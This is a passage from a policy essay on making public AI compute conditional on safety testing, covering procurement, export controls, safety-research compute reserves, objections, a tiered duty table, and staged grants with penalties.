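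Governments also buy AI services, and through procurement they can influence companies that would never apply for free chips. EuroHPC could use the contract already in its gigafactory tender to do this, by refusing to pay for any hosted model that lacked independent test results. Hosted models fall under the service layer, which makes up half of the first public order at a medium site. The EU and the host country may spend up to €200 million at such a site in the first phase, so up to €100 million of purchases could depend on the tests. That would matter to a European model company, but much less to a frontier company with billions in revenue.

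Export controls are faster and harsher. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Withdrawing public computing hours could not have had such an effect on Anthropic. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the government's recent approach as licensing in practice, although the President's order on the subject disclaims any licensing requirement. But companies cannot easily plan for a power that officials use case by case. Under a published testing rule, they would know in advance what to do. Other governments also have weaker export controls, because most leading developers and chip designers are American.

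A condition on public compute is therefore useful mainly where the law does not apply. The AI Act largely exempts research models that nobody has put on the market, and Britain has no equivalent to the Act's testing rules. In both the EU and Britain, public machines can supply enough computing to train a hazardous biological model.

### Computing reserved for safety research

Governments can also give computing to people who want to study AI safety, without having to force anyone to comply. Sastry and colleagues recommend using subsidised compute to speed up technologies that reduce risk, such as defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. *Future of compute review*, an evidence submission to an earlier British government review, also recommended more academic computing, especially for safety and security research.

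Britain has gone furthest in this direction. In its compute roadmap, the UK government promised dedicated compute access for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping AI systems under human control, with grants of up to £1 million and Amazon cloud credits worth up to £5 million. At £3 an hour for an H100, £5 million would buy about 1.7 million hours, equivalent to running all of Isambard-AI for nearly two weeks.

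American researchers depend more on donations, such as the credits OpenAI set aside for safety work in the NAIRR pilot. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives safety researchers free use of 80 A100s. These can supply about 700,000 GPU-hours a year, half as many as the largest award in Britain's open call, which uses newer chips.

These are small sums compared with what a single company can spend. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, based on rough labels from one week. If half of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 went to research, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, its safety work used the equivalent of about 36,000 H100s, more than six times the size of Isambard-AI.

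Independent researchers can still do work that companies neglect or have reason to avoid, such as checking a company's safety claims. Much of this work involves running and modifying existing models, which takes far less computing than training new ones. If Britain reserved a tenth of Isambard-AI for it, researchers would have 4.8 million hours a year, enough for 95 projects of 50,000 hours each. Programme staff would have to decide what counts as safety research, since work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful. UKRI's reviewers could judge this for each project, as they already judge novelty and ethics.

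A reserve would also help with compulsory testing later. Few people can test a model for dangerous abilities, and requiring tests as a condition of use would achieve little without them.

### Objections to a safety condition

A safety condition on public compute would apply to people who pose little danger, but not to frontier companies. Most users of public machines build small models, and more of them now come from outside computer science. Technopolis found that AI-related research grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years. A historian who sorts letters by topic, for example, should not have to write a report assessing biological weapons risks.

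The solution is to match safety requirements to the level of risk. Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers, from open access for learning to structured access for vetted organisations at the frontier, and warns against using concerns about frontier systems to justify restricting low-risk ones. A threshold based only on compute hours would miss small biological models, so programmes would also have to ask users what data they plan to train on.

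Extra terms could also leave more chips idle. Companies had committed 33,099 chips to India's programme by early 2026, but users were running only 7,418, and having to pay part of the cost already seems to deter many applicants. The idle chips could run the tests, though. The tests in the Sarvam example would take 360,000 GPU-hours, which the nearly 26,000 unused chips could supply in about 14 hours if they were installed and working. The state would pay for those hours but would not have to buy more hardware.

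A government that has announced a sovereign model, and may own shares in its developer, will be reluctant to announce that the model failed a safety test or to punish the developer. The dispute over Sarvam's Chinese models was an early example of how hard it can be to hold a national champion accountable. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argued that a company with public support must answer for the capabilities it was expected to develop, but that the government's wider industrial policy mattered more. That dispute was not mainly about safety, and a government would find a vague safety clause even easier to waive than an expectation about capabilities. An independent body should therefore decide whether a developer has met the terms.

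In theory, the subsidies themselves could make AI less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a mathematical model in which developers compete to build a dangerous technology and choose how much to spend on safety. Subsidising a developer usually made the outcome safer if it cared much more about safety than its rivals, but often made it less safe if it cared only slightly more. This is plausibly because the subsidy makes the race closer and rivals respond by spending less on safety. Sarvam and EUROPA are too far behind the frontier for this to matter much today. It is still a reason to attach strict terms to any larger subsidy, because a contract can require a developer to spend more on safety than it would choose to.

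Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. A developer could train a model on public chips and then use private ones for the risky work, such as fine-tuning it on biological data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* acknowledges that powerful models give some developers a strong reason to evade controls. The terms should therefore still apply to the model after it leaves the public machine. Even then, an operator would have trouble discovering what a developer did elsewhere, so the terms would work better against carelessness than against deliberate deception.

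### What a workable condition would say

The duties could depend on the size of the award and the kind of data. The table uses hours on Isambard-AI's chips and the operation thresholds from President Biden's 2023 order and the EU's AI Act.

| Project | What the user would have to do |
|---|---|
| Under 69,000 hours, with no biological sequence data | Tick a box confirming the size and the data |
| Training mainly on biological sequences, at any size | Describe possible misuse before starting; above 69,000 hours (10²³ operations), run set tests before sharing the model |
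| 69,000 to 1 million hours | Submit a two-page assessment, and test for any danger it identifies |
| Over 1 million hours | Let an outside evaluator test the model before release, publish a summary and report serious incidents |
| Over 6.9 million hours (10²⁵ operations) | All of the above, plus the tests that the AI Act requires of the largest models |

Gateway projects in Britain and both fast routes for companies in the EU would fall in the first row, unless they trained on biological sequences. So would most of India's ordinary projects, if they are close to the average size. Only a few dozen developers would have to pay for an outside evaluation. The programme should add the testing hours to the award, so a team doesn't have to choose between testing its model and finishing it.

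The operator should grant the hours in instalments and hold back the last part until the evaluator has the model. In the Sarvam example, the subsidy on a fifth of the hours would be about ₹20 crore, barely above the ₹19 crore cost of the tests, so the programme should hold back at least a third. To prevent delay, the contract should give the evaluator a deadline, such as 30 days, after which the developer may release the model unless the evaluator has found a specific danger.

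The contract needs another penalty that applies after the hours run out. A company that broke the terms could have to repay its subsidy, and a university could lose eligibility for new awards for a year. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends transparent eligibility criteria, independent review and contractual safeguards for public compute in general. A safety condition needs the same features, and the programme should publish each decision to waive or enforce it.

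UKRI could try this first in its next open call. Applicants already agree to its terms when they log in, hosts can withdraw hours, and reviewers score an answer on responsible research. UKRI would need to add only the tests, the instalments and an evaluator, which could be the AI Security Institute.
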